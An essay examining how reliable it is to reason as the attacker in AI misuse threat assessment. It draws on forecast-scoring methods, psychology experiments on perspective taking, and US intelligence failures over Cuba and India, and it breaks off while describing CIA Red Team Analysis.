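# How Reliable Is Reasoning as the Attacker in AI Threat Assessment?

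## What it means to reason as the attacker, and how the result can be checked

Threat assessment means identifying who or what could do harm and judging how serious the danger is. When the danger comes from a person or group, assessors often rely on adversary perspective taking, in which they reason as if the attacker's goals, knowledge and constraints were their own. Soldiers and intelligence analysts used this method long before AI developers adopted it to ask how people might misuse their models.

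Suppose a company is about to release an AI model that writes fluent messages in dozens of languages, and a manager asks an analyst how a criminal group would use it. The group makes its money from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The analyst has never met anyone in the group, so she imagines being in it, with a small team, some rented servers, a strong wish to stay out of prison and a need for victims who pay quickly. She readily concludes that the group would have the model write emails that trick hospital staff into giving up their passwords, because a hospital cannot stay offline for long. She may well be right, but any part of her answer that goes beyond the known facts about the group comes from her imagination. She therefore risks mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary reasons and values things as she does.

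### Intent, capability and opportunity

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010), in its *Risk Lexicon*, defines threat assessment as the process, or the product, of identifying or evaluating anything with the potential to harm life, information, operations or property. The definition is broad enough to include floods. For deliberate attacks, DHS says assessors commonly consider the adversary's intent and capability. British guidance adds opportunity. *Integrating Threat Intelligence*, a guide by the security firm Context Information Security for organisations that defend networks, explains all three with examples. Intent is what the attacker is after, such as credit card details for an organised crime group. Capability is the money, skill and people the attacker can call on. Opportunity is an opening on the victim's side, such as a vulnerable server or an upcoming event that makes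 an employee more likely to open a forged email.

According to that guide, a credible threat must have all three. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 handbook, *Cyber Primer*, instead refers to understanding the "sum" of the three factors. The word is probably used loosely, since in a literal sum strong intent could make up for a complete lack of means. A product is closer to the idea, because it is zero if any factor is zero.

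Of the three elements, intent is the one for which assessors rely most on perspective taking, because it usually has the least direct evidence. A technician can look for flaws in servers, and tools leave traces, but intent is harder to observe. The *Cyber Primer* calls it the most critical component and concedes that it may be unknown, in which case assessors have to infer it from what the adversary does.

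AI threat assessment uses the attacker's viewpoint in several ways. The most basic is the threat model, which describes who might attack, their aims and means, the steps they would take and the effect. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, recommends that threat models cover the real-world cost and feasibility of misuse as well as attackers' motives, incentives and capabilities. Risk modellers then assign numbers to combinations of actor, target and method, as in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

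Red teams act or reason as the opponent to test a plan, a system or a judgment. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Red Team*, a summary of Micah Zenko's book of that name, distinguishes them from "B teams", which offer a rival analysis from the policymaker's own side. AI developers also use the term in a narrower sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses capability evaluations to establish whether a model needs safeguards against misuse, and red teaming to establish whether those safeguards are good enough.

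A wargame adds an opponent who responds. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) defines it as an exercise without actual forces, in which players representing the opposing sides make decisions that change the course of events. In trials with volunteers, researchers give one group access to an AI model, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two perform a task. The comparison estimates uplift, which is the increase in what an attacker can achieve by having the AI. The volunteers don't need to imagine being criminals, because they stand in for attackers by having what is supposed to be a matching level of skill. Some researchers now use a language model instead of a person and give it a persona, a description of a character, group or expert to act as. In all of these exercises, a person or a model serves as a proxy for the attacker because the real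 attacker is not available.

### A possible attack, a choice and a probability

The manager who receives the analyst's answer can take it as one item on a list of possible attacks, as a prediction that this group will choose hospitals, or as a statement that such an attack is likely. Readers tend to take a confident memo in the last way. These are different claims, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

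A defender can test whether an attack is possible by trying it. With a hospital's consent, testers could have the model write phishing emails, send them to staff and count the passwords that come back. They would need to know very little about the criminals. Success would prove that the attack is feasible, but failure may only mean that the testers missed something. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Similarly, confirming every attack on a list would not prove that the list is complete.

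A prediction of what an attacking group will choose can be checked against what the group then did, given the options it had. Showing that an attack is feasible is not enough, because the group has other ways of making money. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) describes adoption by attackers as depending partly on factors outside the model, including whether the AI substantially cuts the cost of existing operations and whether it gets past defences at least as well as the old tools. A gang whose current emails already bring in enough passwords may not bother with the new model, however well it writes.

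An analyst who estimates the probability of an attack has to state a number, an event and a period. UK government guidance on threat assessment uses a scale from "very low" to "very high" to rate each actor. Such ratings may be enough to set priorities, but nobody can check afterwards whether "high" was correct unless the assessor has defined it. One case is not enough to test even a numerical estimate. If the analyst says 10% and the attack happens, she may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten when such an attack occurs.

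DHS gives a small calculation that makes the gap between weakness and risk easy to see. An attacker attempts an attack with probability 0.05, guards fail to stop it with probability 0.1, and security equipment fails with probability 0.3. The chance of a successful attack is

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

Now suppose a red team gets past the guards and the equipment every time it tries. If real attackers are as good, both failure probabilities rise to 1 and the chance of a successful attack goes from 0.15% to 5%. That is a good reason to fix the building. But the exercise did not measure the 0.05 probability that anyone attempts an attack, or whether that probability would rise if criminals heard about the weakness.

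The same caution applies to tests of AI models. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that benchmarks are most useful as signs that a capability exists. They are poor measures of how likely anyone is to use it or what the consequences would be.

### Fidelity and predictive accuracy

People who judge a red team or a role-playing language model often ask whether the portrayal was realistic. They are asking about fidelity, which is how closely a portrayal matches the documented traits or conduct of the real party. Predictive accuracy is how well forecasts match what that party went on to do. A former detective might reproduce a ransomware gang's slang, grievances and working hours exactly and still predict the wrong victim. A rule such as "they will do what they did last time" may predict quite well without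 portraying anyone.

Portraying the attacker faithfully should help somewhat, since giving the portrayal the right budget and skills rules out attacks that the real group could not carry out. How much it helps has to be tested, and a convincing performance is not evidence either way. The documented record is also skewed toward groups that investigators have managed to study, which may not be typical.

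Fidelity cannot be checked unless someone has specified the attacker. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Magic was fairly specific in one passage, describing an attacker with the talent of a computer science undergraduate, three months of time and $1 million of computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and several described no actor at all. Some of the same policies promise realistic testing, but Zhang objects that realism depends on the actor, so the promise cannot be checked until the developer specifies one.

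A language model playing a criminal can also look faithful to the role simply because the criminal would do roughly what the model would have done anyway. *ANIMASK* (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated story worlds, had models play the characters, and compared each decision with what the same model would do without the persona. On three choices in four, the model's default behaviour already fell within what the persona would accept, so most of the apparent obedience to the role was not evidence that the role had changed anything. On about one choice in six, the model followed its more cautious default when the persona called for something bolder. The characters came from fiction and were not attackers, but the same concern applies to models playing attackers.

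### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the analyst now assigns probabilities to four possible next targets of the ransomware group, giving a hospital 0.5, a bank 0.2, a town council 0.2 and a freight company 0.1. The group then attacks the hospital.

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the forecaster's first choice was right, as hers was here. Someone picking at random among four targets would be right 25% of the time, so her hit rate over many such cases should be compared with 25%. Random guessing can be too easy a benchmark, though. If gangs of this kind attack hospitals six times in ten, anyone who always answers "hospital" will score 60% with no insight into any particular gang. The hit rate also doesn't account for confidence, since a forecaster who gives the hospital a probability of 0.5 gets the same credit as one who gives it 0.99.

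The Brier score takes confidence into account. For each option, subtract what happened (1 for the target attacked, 0 for the others) from the forecast probability, square the difference, and add up the results:

(0.5 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34.

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong target scores 2. For yes-or-no questions, many researchers count only the squared error on "yes", which halves the scale, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Scores from two studies can be compared directly only if both use the same version.

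Mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them, which here gives (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25. The table compares the analyst with someone who spreads probability evenly and with someone who is certain of the hospital.

| Forecast | Brier score if the hospital is hit | Brier score if the bank is hit | Mean absolute error if the hospital is hit | Mean absolute error if the bank is hit |
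|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Even spread (0.25 each) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Certain of the hospital | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Had the group gone for the bank, the analyst would have done worse on both measures than someone who admitted to knowing nothing.

Mean absolute error can reward the analyst for overstating her confidence, while the Brier score rewards honesty. If her numbers are exactly the true chances, reporting them honestly gives an expected mean absolute error of 0.33, but claiming to be certain of the hospital lowers it to 0.25. The same overstatement worsens her expected Brier score from 0.66 to 1.00. Mean absolute error is better suited to forecasts of quantities. If a forecaster says that 30% of a group will accept an offer and 45% do, the error is 15 percentage points, and an average of such errors is easy to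 interpret.

### Why warnings are hard to check

All of these scores require a supply of known outcomes, which ransomware attacks are common enough to provide, at least in principle. Catastrophic attacks are too rare, and DHS accepts that past frequencies generally cannot give a precise probability for them. Analysts can still state a subjective probability, a degree of belief based on their evidence, even for an event that has never happened, but such an estimate is hard to test. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a certain attack at 5% a year and another at 1%, and no such attack occurs for twenty years. If the years are independent, the probability of that outcome is about 36% under the first estimate and 82% under the second, so two decades of data favour the lower estimate by little more than two to one. A small sample can also make guessing look like skill, since a person choosing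 at random among four targets each time will get at least four out of eight right about 11% of the time.

Attackers also hide. CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* lists concealed intentions and capabilities among the perennial problems of intelligence. Context Information Security describes intruders who route their traffic through other victims' machines around the world and change their tools for each campaign or even each victim. Evidence of AI use is even scarcer. A hospital that receives a forged email may never learn who sent it, let alone whether a model wrote it, and Jackson and colleagues note that the usual portals for tracking software vulnerabilities do not typically record whether AI contributed. They also expect attacks made without AI to become harder to identify as criminals build AI into their ordinary work. That would remove the baseline for measuring uplift from incident data.

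A correct prediction can look wrong if defenders act on it. If an analyst warns that a gang will attack hospitals and the hospitals tighten their defences, the gang may give up, wait, or attack the town council instead. DHS calls this kind of adjustment "threat shifting", and gives the example of barriers around one of several neighbouring government buildings, which may lead attackers to choose an unprotected one. The analyst's prediction would then count as a miss, even if she understood the gang perfectly. But an analyst who was wrong from the start could also claim that the warning scared the attackers off.

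A conditional forecast, such as "if hospitals change nothing, the group will attack one by June", helps a little, but it cannot be scored if the hospitals do change something. Researchers can avoid this problem by using past conflicts that the forecasters do not recognise, or experiments in which the other party's choice is recorded and no warning can affect it. Both provide outcomes to check forecasts against, though usually from people who are not attackers.

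## Imagining another mind: what the psychology experiments found

Psychologists can test guesses about other minds fairly easily, because the person whose thoughts a participant is guessing can usually tell the researchers the answer. Participants guess what a stranger feels, how a spouse will answer a survey, or how a listener will take an ambiguous remark. Most of these experiments don't involve crime or war, but an assessor who imagines being in a ransomware gang relies on much the same ability, so it helps to know how accurate people's guesses are when researchers can check them.

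### Starting from one's own view

According to the leading account, which Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) tested in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, people estimate another person's view by starting from their own, the anchor. If they know that the other person has different information or a different background, they move some way from the anchor and check whether the new estimate is plausible. If it isn't, they keep adjusting until an estimate seems good enough. Because they approach the range of plausible answers from their own side, they tend to stop at its near edge, too close to their own view. Psychologists call this error egocentric bias, meaning a pull toward one's own viewpoint rather than selfishness.

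In one of the five studies, the researchers played students part of a Queen song backwards. They told about half of the students beforehand to listen for the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana", and 88% of that group heard them, while nobody in the other group did. The informed students expected about half of their peers to hear the phrase, even though they knew those peers would get no hint.

The evidence that people stop at the near edge comes from an experiment with ambiguous emails. Students read background information that made an email look either sincere or sarcastic, then estimated how many of 100 people would take it as sincere. When the information pointed to sincerity, the average estimate was 78. Other students who read the same information were asked only for a plausible range, and they gave 64 to 78. When the information pointed to sarcasm, the average estimate was 61 and the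 range was 59 to 73. In both cases the estimate was at or near the end of the range closest to what the students privately knew.

Adjusting takes effort, so hurrying people makes them more egocentric. With three seconds to answer, students predicted that a listener would hear sarcasm in 66% of the phone messages they knew to be sarcastic and in 28% of those they knew to be sincere. Without the deadline, the figures were 50% and 45%, so what the students knew made almost no difference to their predictions. Offering a reward also made people less egocentric. Students who had tasted labelled cups of Coke and Pepsi expected 65% of people to tell the drinks apart without labels, but only 54% when the best estimate could win a $50 gift certificate. In an earlier test, 50% of people could tell them apart. The students in these tasks knew in which direction to adjust, though, while an analyst thinking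 about a stranger's motives often doesn't.

Van Boven, a co-author of the 2004 paper, and other colleagues later described taking another person's emotional perspective as two judgments. People first estimate how they themselves would react in the situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and the other person. An analyst imagining a gang member who has just lost his income could therefore misjudge both how she would behave if she were broke and how he differs from her. A language model playing an attacker may also project its own tendencies, though not necessarily by these steps.

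### An analyst who knows the weak point

Suppose a hospital's security analyst knows that an old maintenance account still has its factory password. Her manager asks what share of competent intruders would find it within a week. The account is obvious to her, so she starts near 90%. Then she remembers that outsiders have no list of accounts, and lowers her estimate to 75%. They would also have to find the login page, which the hospital doesn't advertise, so she lowers it to 60%. That seems plausible, and she reports it. If the manager had asked for a range, she might have said 20% to 60% and noticed that her answer was at the top.

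Now suppose the hospital gives ten outside testers only the information an intruder could get, and two of them find the account. Ten testers are too few for a precise figure, but if 20% is about right, her estimate was three times too high. Any risk figure she gets by multiplying the chance of an attempt by that estimate will also be three times too high. The numbers are invented, but the students made the same error with the song. Unlike her, the testers don't have to imagine not knowing about the account.

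The account predicts the opposite mistake for a flaw that the analyst missed until a colleague pointed it out. She would start from the assumption that nobody would see it, and might rate the flaw as harder to find than it is.

### Trying harder to see the other side

An obvious remedy would be to tell people to try harder to imagine the other person's point of view. For *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) gave 336 people a description of experiments that tested this. About 68% predicted that the instruction would make participants more accurate, and 16% predicted that it would make them less accurate. The researchers had also expected a benefit, and they ran 25 experiments partly because they kept looking for a task that would show one.

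Experiments 1 to 15 used standard tests with strangers. Participants identified emotions from faces, eyes or body postures, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or judged whether someone on video was lying. The researchers told one group to imagine being the other person and gave the control group no special instructions. In experiments 16 to 24, participants predicted how a romantic partner or someone they had just met would answer questions about topics such as activities, films, jokes, art and consumer opinions. The researchers either gave these control groups no advice or told them to use whatever strategy they thought best.

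The table gives the effect of the instruction as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A *d* of around 0.2 is usually considered small. A negative *d* means the instructed group was less accurate, less confident or less egocentric than the control group.

| Experiments | Accuracy | Confidence | Egocentrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15, strangers in pictures and videos | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.28, on a separate test in four experiments |
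| 16–24, partners and new acquaintances | −0.16, −0.10 or −0.01, depending on the measure | 0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 or −0.14 (not significant) |

In the separate test of egocentrism, a girl puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimate how likely the girl is to look first in the red container. They know that the violin is there and she doesn't, so a high estimate means that they are attributing their own knowledge to her. The instruction reduced those estimates but did not improve accuracy on the other tests.

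Pooling all 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found an effect on accuracy of −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to −0.13. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who tried to take the other's perspective did about as well as someone at the 41st percentile of the control group. This loss is small. Few of the individual experiments showed it clearly, and one experiment with fake smiles found a gain. The evidence is too weak to conclude that imagining another mind generally makes people worse at understanding it, but there is much stronger evidence that the instruction doesn't help.

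Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. In the first fifteen experiments, people who received the instruction said they tried harder to adopt the other person's perspective, and they took longer to answer. The researchers also told some groups to think especially hard, trust their intuition or mimic the other person's expression, but none of these instructions significantly improved accuracy.

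The control participants also had to work out what someone else thought, and they often did better than chance. The experiments therefore test whether making a deliberate effort to imagine being the other person improves on an ordinary guess. A manager makes a similar choice when she tells an analyst to "think like the attacker" instead of simply asking what the attacker will do.

### Less egocentric, no more accurate

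Moving away from one's own view helps only if the other person's view is different and lies in the direction of the move. Suppose Anna rates a statement 6 on a seven-point scale and has to predict how two friends will rate it. One would say 6 and the other 2. If she projects her own answer onto both, her errors are 0 and 4, an average of 2. If she tries to be less self-centred and predicts 4 for both, her errors are 2 and 2, still an average of 2. Her predictions are less egocentric but no more accurate. To do better, she would have to know which friend disagrees with her.

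Adjusting away from one's own view makes predictions worse when most of the people being predicted share that view. Eyal and colleagues cite an older study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by projecting their own. In Eyal and colleagues' experiments, telling people to rely on their own opinions made their predictions clearly more egocentric but did not significantly reduce accuracy. They also object that many earlier studies chose topics on which two groups were already known to disagree. On those topics, any move away from one's own view will look like insight, just as guessing "tails" less often will improve a person's score with a two-headed coin.

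This matters for the usual advice against mirror-imaging. An analyst who wants to stay out of prison may first assume that a criminal gang does too, then decide that criminals are different and don't much care. If the gang cares a great deal, her first, more egocentric assumption was more accurate.

When people imagine an opponent's view, they may not start from their own. Epley and colleagues suggest that a logger thinking about an environmentalist will probably treat his own view as irrelevant and consult a stereotype, and they note that partisans tend to overestimate how much the other side differs from them. In *Be Mindwise*, an extract from his book *Mindwise*, Epley (2014) describes an experiment in which groups of four negotiated over shared fishing grounds. Participants who first considered what each of the others would think was a fair catch became more distrustful and planned to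 take more fish, which ruined the simulated fishery faster. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) attribute such effects to the cynical theories about others' behavior that people bring to mind when they consider a competitor's position.

So an analyst can overestimate how much attackers share her knowledge and underestimate how much they share her caution. Telling her to adjust further from her own perspective would reduce the first error but worsen the second.

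### Asking the other person, or sharing the situation

For their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. In each couple, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. Their partners answered in words, which the predictors still had to convert into numbers on a seven-point scale.

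| Strategy | Average error (scale points) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever seemed best | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 1.15–1.21 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Unsurprisingly, asking works. More worryingly, the last column shows that people who had imagined their partner's day thought they had done nearly as well as those who had been given the answers. When the researchers asked for a general confidence rating instead of a count, the groups did not differ reliably. An analyst's feeling that she understands how the attacker thinks is therefore poor evidence that she does.

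Participants who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, as expected, because the researchers had chosen statements that were unrelated to one another. Defenders may face the same limit. They can't interview a gang that is still operating, though investigators sometimes obtain its messages or speak to former members. Learning how the gang sets its ransom demands won't necessarily help anyone predict which hospital it will attack.

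An American officer in Afghanistan told Epley about a telephone line for reporting Taliban fighters. The officer's unit had advertised it at great expense, but hardly anyone called. The Americans assumed that people didn't know the number or didn't want to inform. When they finally asked, they learned that the Taliban shut down the phone towers before coming into town. This is one officer's story, but it shows how people can misread others by looking for an explanation in their minds rather than their circumstances.

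*Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017) reports five experiments that bear directly on that distinction. They compared reading a stranger's face with experiencing what the stranger experienced. The Association for Psychological Science describes the set-up in *To Understand Others' Minds, 'Being' Them Beats Reading Them*. Twelve people rated their feelings about 50 pictures, from very unpleasant to very pleasant, while a webcam recorded their faces. Another 73 people then predicted the ratings after seeing the pictures, the recordings or both. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate than those who saw only the faces, and seeing the face as well as the picture did not improve accuracy.

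In the second experiment, predictors could choose their method, and only about half chose the pictures. In the third, they could choose again before every prediction, and still picked the pictures only 48% of the time. In the fourth, the researchers asked the people on camera to be as expressive as possible, which did not change the result. In the fifth, participants tried to work out how they had felt a month earlier. They did better by looking at the pictures again than by watching recordings of their own faces, though they had expected the opposite. Zhou and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to people overestimating how much faces reveal and how much reactions to the same thing differ from person to person.

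These results are consistent with the 25 experiments. The predictors who saw the pictures received new information about the other person's situation, which they could not have got from being told to imagine it. For a red team, the equivalent is to work with the attacker's actual tools, budget and view of the network, as the ten testers did at the hospital.

That should work best where people react alike, as they mostly do to a picture of a wound or a puppy. It should work less well for a tester who is given the gang's laptop, because he doesn't have the gang's debts, loyalties or fear of a rival. Eyal and colleagues similarly argue that walking around a room blindfolded is a poor simulation of having been blind since birth.

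### Negotiators who did better

The best-known evidence that it helps to imagine an opponent's thoughts comes from business students. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) report three studies. In two of them, students negotiated the sale of a petrol station, but the buyer could not pay the seller's minimum price. A deal was possible only if the pair discovered compatible interests beyond the price. For instance, the seller would need a job after a sailing trip, and the buyer needed managers.

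In the first study, pairs who scored higher on a questionnaire about their habit of considering other viewpoints were more likely to reach a deal. In the second, the researchers gave buyers different instructions. Pairs reached a deal 76% of the time when the buyer tried to understand what the seller was thinking, 54% when the buyer concentrated on the seller's feelings, and 39% in the control group, where the buyer focused on his or her own role. The difference between the 54% and 39% rates was not statistically significant.

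The third study used a job negotiation in which each issue was worth points. Recruiters who considered the candidate's thoughts earned an average of 6,220 points, compared with 5,515 for those in the control group. The two sides' combined total was also higher, at 12,150 points compared with 10,961, out of a possible 13,200.

These are respectable gains in bargaining, but nobody checked whether the negotiators could correctly state what the other side wanted. Better understanding may have produced the gains, but so could a greater willingness to cooperate or more attention to what the other person said. A buyer curious about the seller's plans may also simply ask, and the seller in this exercise had good reason to answer, whereas attackers don't usually have a hidden interest in reaching a deal with the hospital.

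The control groups also differed. Galinsky and colleagues compared thinking about the opponent with thinking about one's own role, whereas every participant in the 25 experiments was already thinking about someone else. Both findings can therefore be true. Hospital managers who never consider attackers may well benefit from starting to, if only because they will recall things they already know, but an analyst whose job is to predict attackers has less to gain from being told to try harder to imagine what they think.

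Eyal and colleagues discuss one other experiment, which did report better judgment. People who took the perspective of possible partners in a money-sharing game were better at telling generous partners from selfish ones than people who tried to empathise with them. However, the partners were fictional, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it agreed with their own assessment.

### From strangers and spouses to attackers

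These studies mostly tested students, online workers, museum visitors and couples. None tested trained red teamers, who may know more about their targets and may have learned to distrust their first idea. Training could help if it includes feedback. *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021) used the sarcastic-message task and found that people made more accurate predictions after learning how listeners had understood a message. Threat assessors seldom get such feedback, for the same reasons that their warnings are hard to check.

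Experience without feedback is less reassuring. Epley recalls that 1,167 retired American officers warned that letting gay soldiers serve openly would badly damage the armed forces. The Pentagon surveyed some 115,000 serving soldiers, 70% of whom expected no effect or a positive one, and a study a year after the change found it had been a "non-event". The officers knew the army very well, but some may have been arguing for a policy more than making a forecast, so this is not a clean test of expertise.

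Most of the people whose minds participants tried to read were neither hostile nor hiding anything. The lie-detection experiment came closest to testing targets who conceal something. Half of its ten videos showed lies, so guessing would give five correct answers on average. The control group averaged 4.9 and the perspective takers 4.8, though both groups thought they had got between six and seven right. In another experiment, business students played either a manager or the senior partner assessing him, and the two roles had conflicting views of the manager's prospects. Taking the other's perspective did not significantly improve the students' predictions on any of four measures.

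An attacker's choice may still be easier to predict than a spouse's opinion of London. A gang that needs money within a month and can't afford custom software has fewer options than a person filling in a survey. Studies of role thinking, in which people predict decisions in actual conflicts, are closer to the task of predicting an attacker. *Through a looking glass, darkly* (Epley and Eyal, 2019), a review of the wider research, concludes that perspective taking is likely to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances, which allows for such exceptions.

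None of these experiments tested whether imagining an attacker helps people think of attacks they would otherwise have missed. It might, even if the imagined attacker doesn't resemble any real one.

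## Mirror-imaging in intelligence analysis and the red team technique used against it

Intelligence agencies were predicting the decisions of hostile or secretive governments long before psychologists ran these experiments, and some of their forecasts are now public. American analysts failed to predict the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and the Indian nuclear tests in 1998, and both failures are standard examples of mirror-imaging. In both cases, they judged that a foreign government would not do something because the analysts themselves thought it was a bad idea.

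### Soviet missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was sending large quantities of arms to Cuba. On 19 September American intelligence agencies jointly concluded in CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The agencies wrote that medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage but would carry a far greater risk than Moscow had accepted before. They thought a submarine base was more likely. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

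Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible for the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that his analysts had no direct evidence of a plan to send missiles, so they reasoned from what they knew about Soviet leaders. Those leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and they must have known how furious Americans were about having a Communist government in Cuba. The analysts concluded that the Soviets would not take such a gamble, least of all in Cuba.

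The weak step is the claim about what the Soviets must have known. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), a critique in the CIA's own journal, found no sign that anyone had tested that claim. The analysts knew how angry Americans were and assumed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew it too, much as the students who had been told the hidden words in a backwards song expected their peers to hear them. In Smith's view, the analysts' model of a Soviet decision maker was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor".

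Drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, Smith writes instead that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared that it would invade Cuba. Khrushchev calculated that if the missiles were ready to fire by the time Washington discovered them, it would not dare to act. By this account, the estimate had his main motive right, since the analysts had written that the Soviets hoped to deter an attack. But, as Kent admitted, they did not ask whether Moscow might use long-range missiles to do it.

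In 1964 Kent guessed that Khrushchev had seen American setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos and concluded that the United States was going soft. This is nearly the reverse of Smith's account, so even knowing the outcome did not settle what Khrushchev had been thinking. Kent also felt partly vindicated by the crisis, because the Americans reacted as strongly as his analysts had expected and the Soviets had to back down. His office missed the decision, he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". This is a reasonable defence of the estimate as a judgement of what Khrushchev should have done, but the American president needed to know what Khrushchev would do, including any mistakes.

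Kent's better defence is that his analysts had little information. An internal review, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), dates the Soviet decision to the spring of 1962 at the latest, and Heitchue (2022) describes how strictly Moscow limited knowledge of the plan. CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand reports from observers and found eight that could be linked to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs taken that month showed no missile sites and repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

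Still, missing information cannot fully explain the error. CIA's director, John McCone, had argued since 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk, and he had no proof either. The evidence was compatible with both views, and the analysts chose between them by asking what a sensible Soviet leader would do. McCone's success doesn't show that he had a better method, since someone in a large organisation will often turn out to be right.

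*In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, a veteran CIA analyst and teacher, explains how ignorance and mirror-imaging combine. Many of the analysts who assessed Khrushchev had studied Soviet leaders for years, and Davis thinks such analysts are right to resent the charge that they simply project American values. Their knowledge is usually good enough, but where it runs out, they fill the gap with what would make sense to someone trained to reason as they do. If Davis is right, mirror-imaging does the most damage where the analyst knows least, and better information reduces the need for it.

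### India's nuclear tests

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, surprised American intelligence. In late 1995 American satellites picked up signs that India was preparing another test. Washington protested and India held off. The CIA later told Congress that India had probably postponed the test because it would damage foreign relations and discourage investors, according to a press report, *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998).

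In March 1998 a coalition led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took office in India. Its manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", Best (1998) told Congress in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*. On 13 April the CIA issued a paper on the new government's prospects, which barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent, according to Richelson (2006) in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*. India carried out nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May.

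CIA's director asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out what had gone wrong. The full report stayed classified, but Jeremiah described his findings to reporters on 2 June. He said that both intelligence officials and policymakers had believed the BJP "would behave as we behave". Western politicians often drop campaign promises once they see the difficulties of office, so the Americans expected the BJP to do the same. They also could not see why India would test if it would lose economic benefits by doing so.

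According to Jeremiah, the BJP meant what it had promised. Its previous government had lasted only 13 days, and it now depended on a coalition of 14 parties, so it wanted to act while it could. He also thought the Americans had paid too little attention to India's security needs and national pride. The CIA's explanation of the 1995 postponement may well have been correct, but it was a mistake to assume that a different government would give the same weight to the same consequences.

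Mirror-imaging explains more here than it does in the Cuban case, because the most important clue was in a public manifesto. But the analysts had reasons to discount it. Best points out that all the major Indian parties wanted to keep the nuclear option open, and that the new prime minister counted as a moderate within the BJP. Indian leaders told American officials that they would first review the country's whole security policy. Very few people in the Indian government knew about the tests, so some of those who gave reassurances may have been sincere. India also hid the preparations from satellites, and the American protest in 1995 may have taught it how. When a reporter asked Jeremiah how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much was an Indian success at keeping a secret, he said the two were "about equal."

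The assumption probably contributed to the lack of information here. The agencies checked the test site regularly but not constantly, and only one analyst was regularly assigned to it. If they had taken the manifesto literally, they would have had good reason to watch more closely, as Jeremiah said they should have. But agencies can miss a nuclear test without mirror-imaging. After the 1974 explosion, investigators blamed the low priority given to India and poor communication between agencies.

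Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts and people who would argue for a different conclusion, but neither is a sure remedy. Best quotes a respected American scholar who wrote after the Indian election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear". Jeremiah conceded that some CIA analysts would say they had already considered the alternatives and reached the same answer as in previous years.

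### Writing a memo as the adversary

In Red Team Analysis, CIA's best-known technique against mirror-imaging, analysts write as if they were the foreign leader. The agency describes it in the 2009 version of *A Tradecraft Primer* as one of twelve structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures that help analysts organise and question their reasoning. CIA classes it as "imaginative thinking".

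A manager first chooses a team that knows the target's personality, way of thinking and surroundings in depth. Speaking the language is not enough, so the primer recommends including people who have lived in the culture, share the target's ethnic background or have worked in a similar setting. The team then works apart from the analysts who normally cover the subject, so that it doesn't absorb their view.

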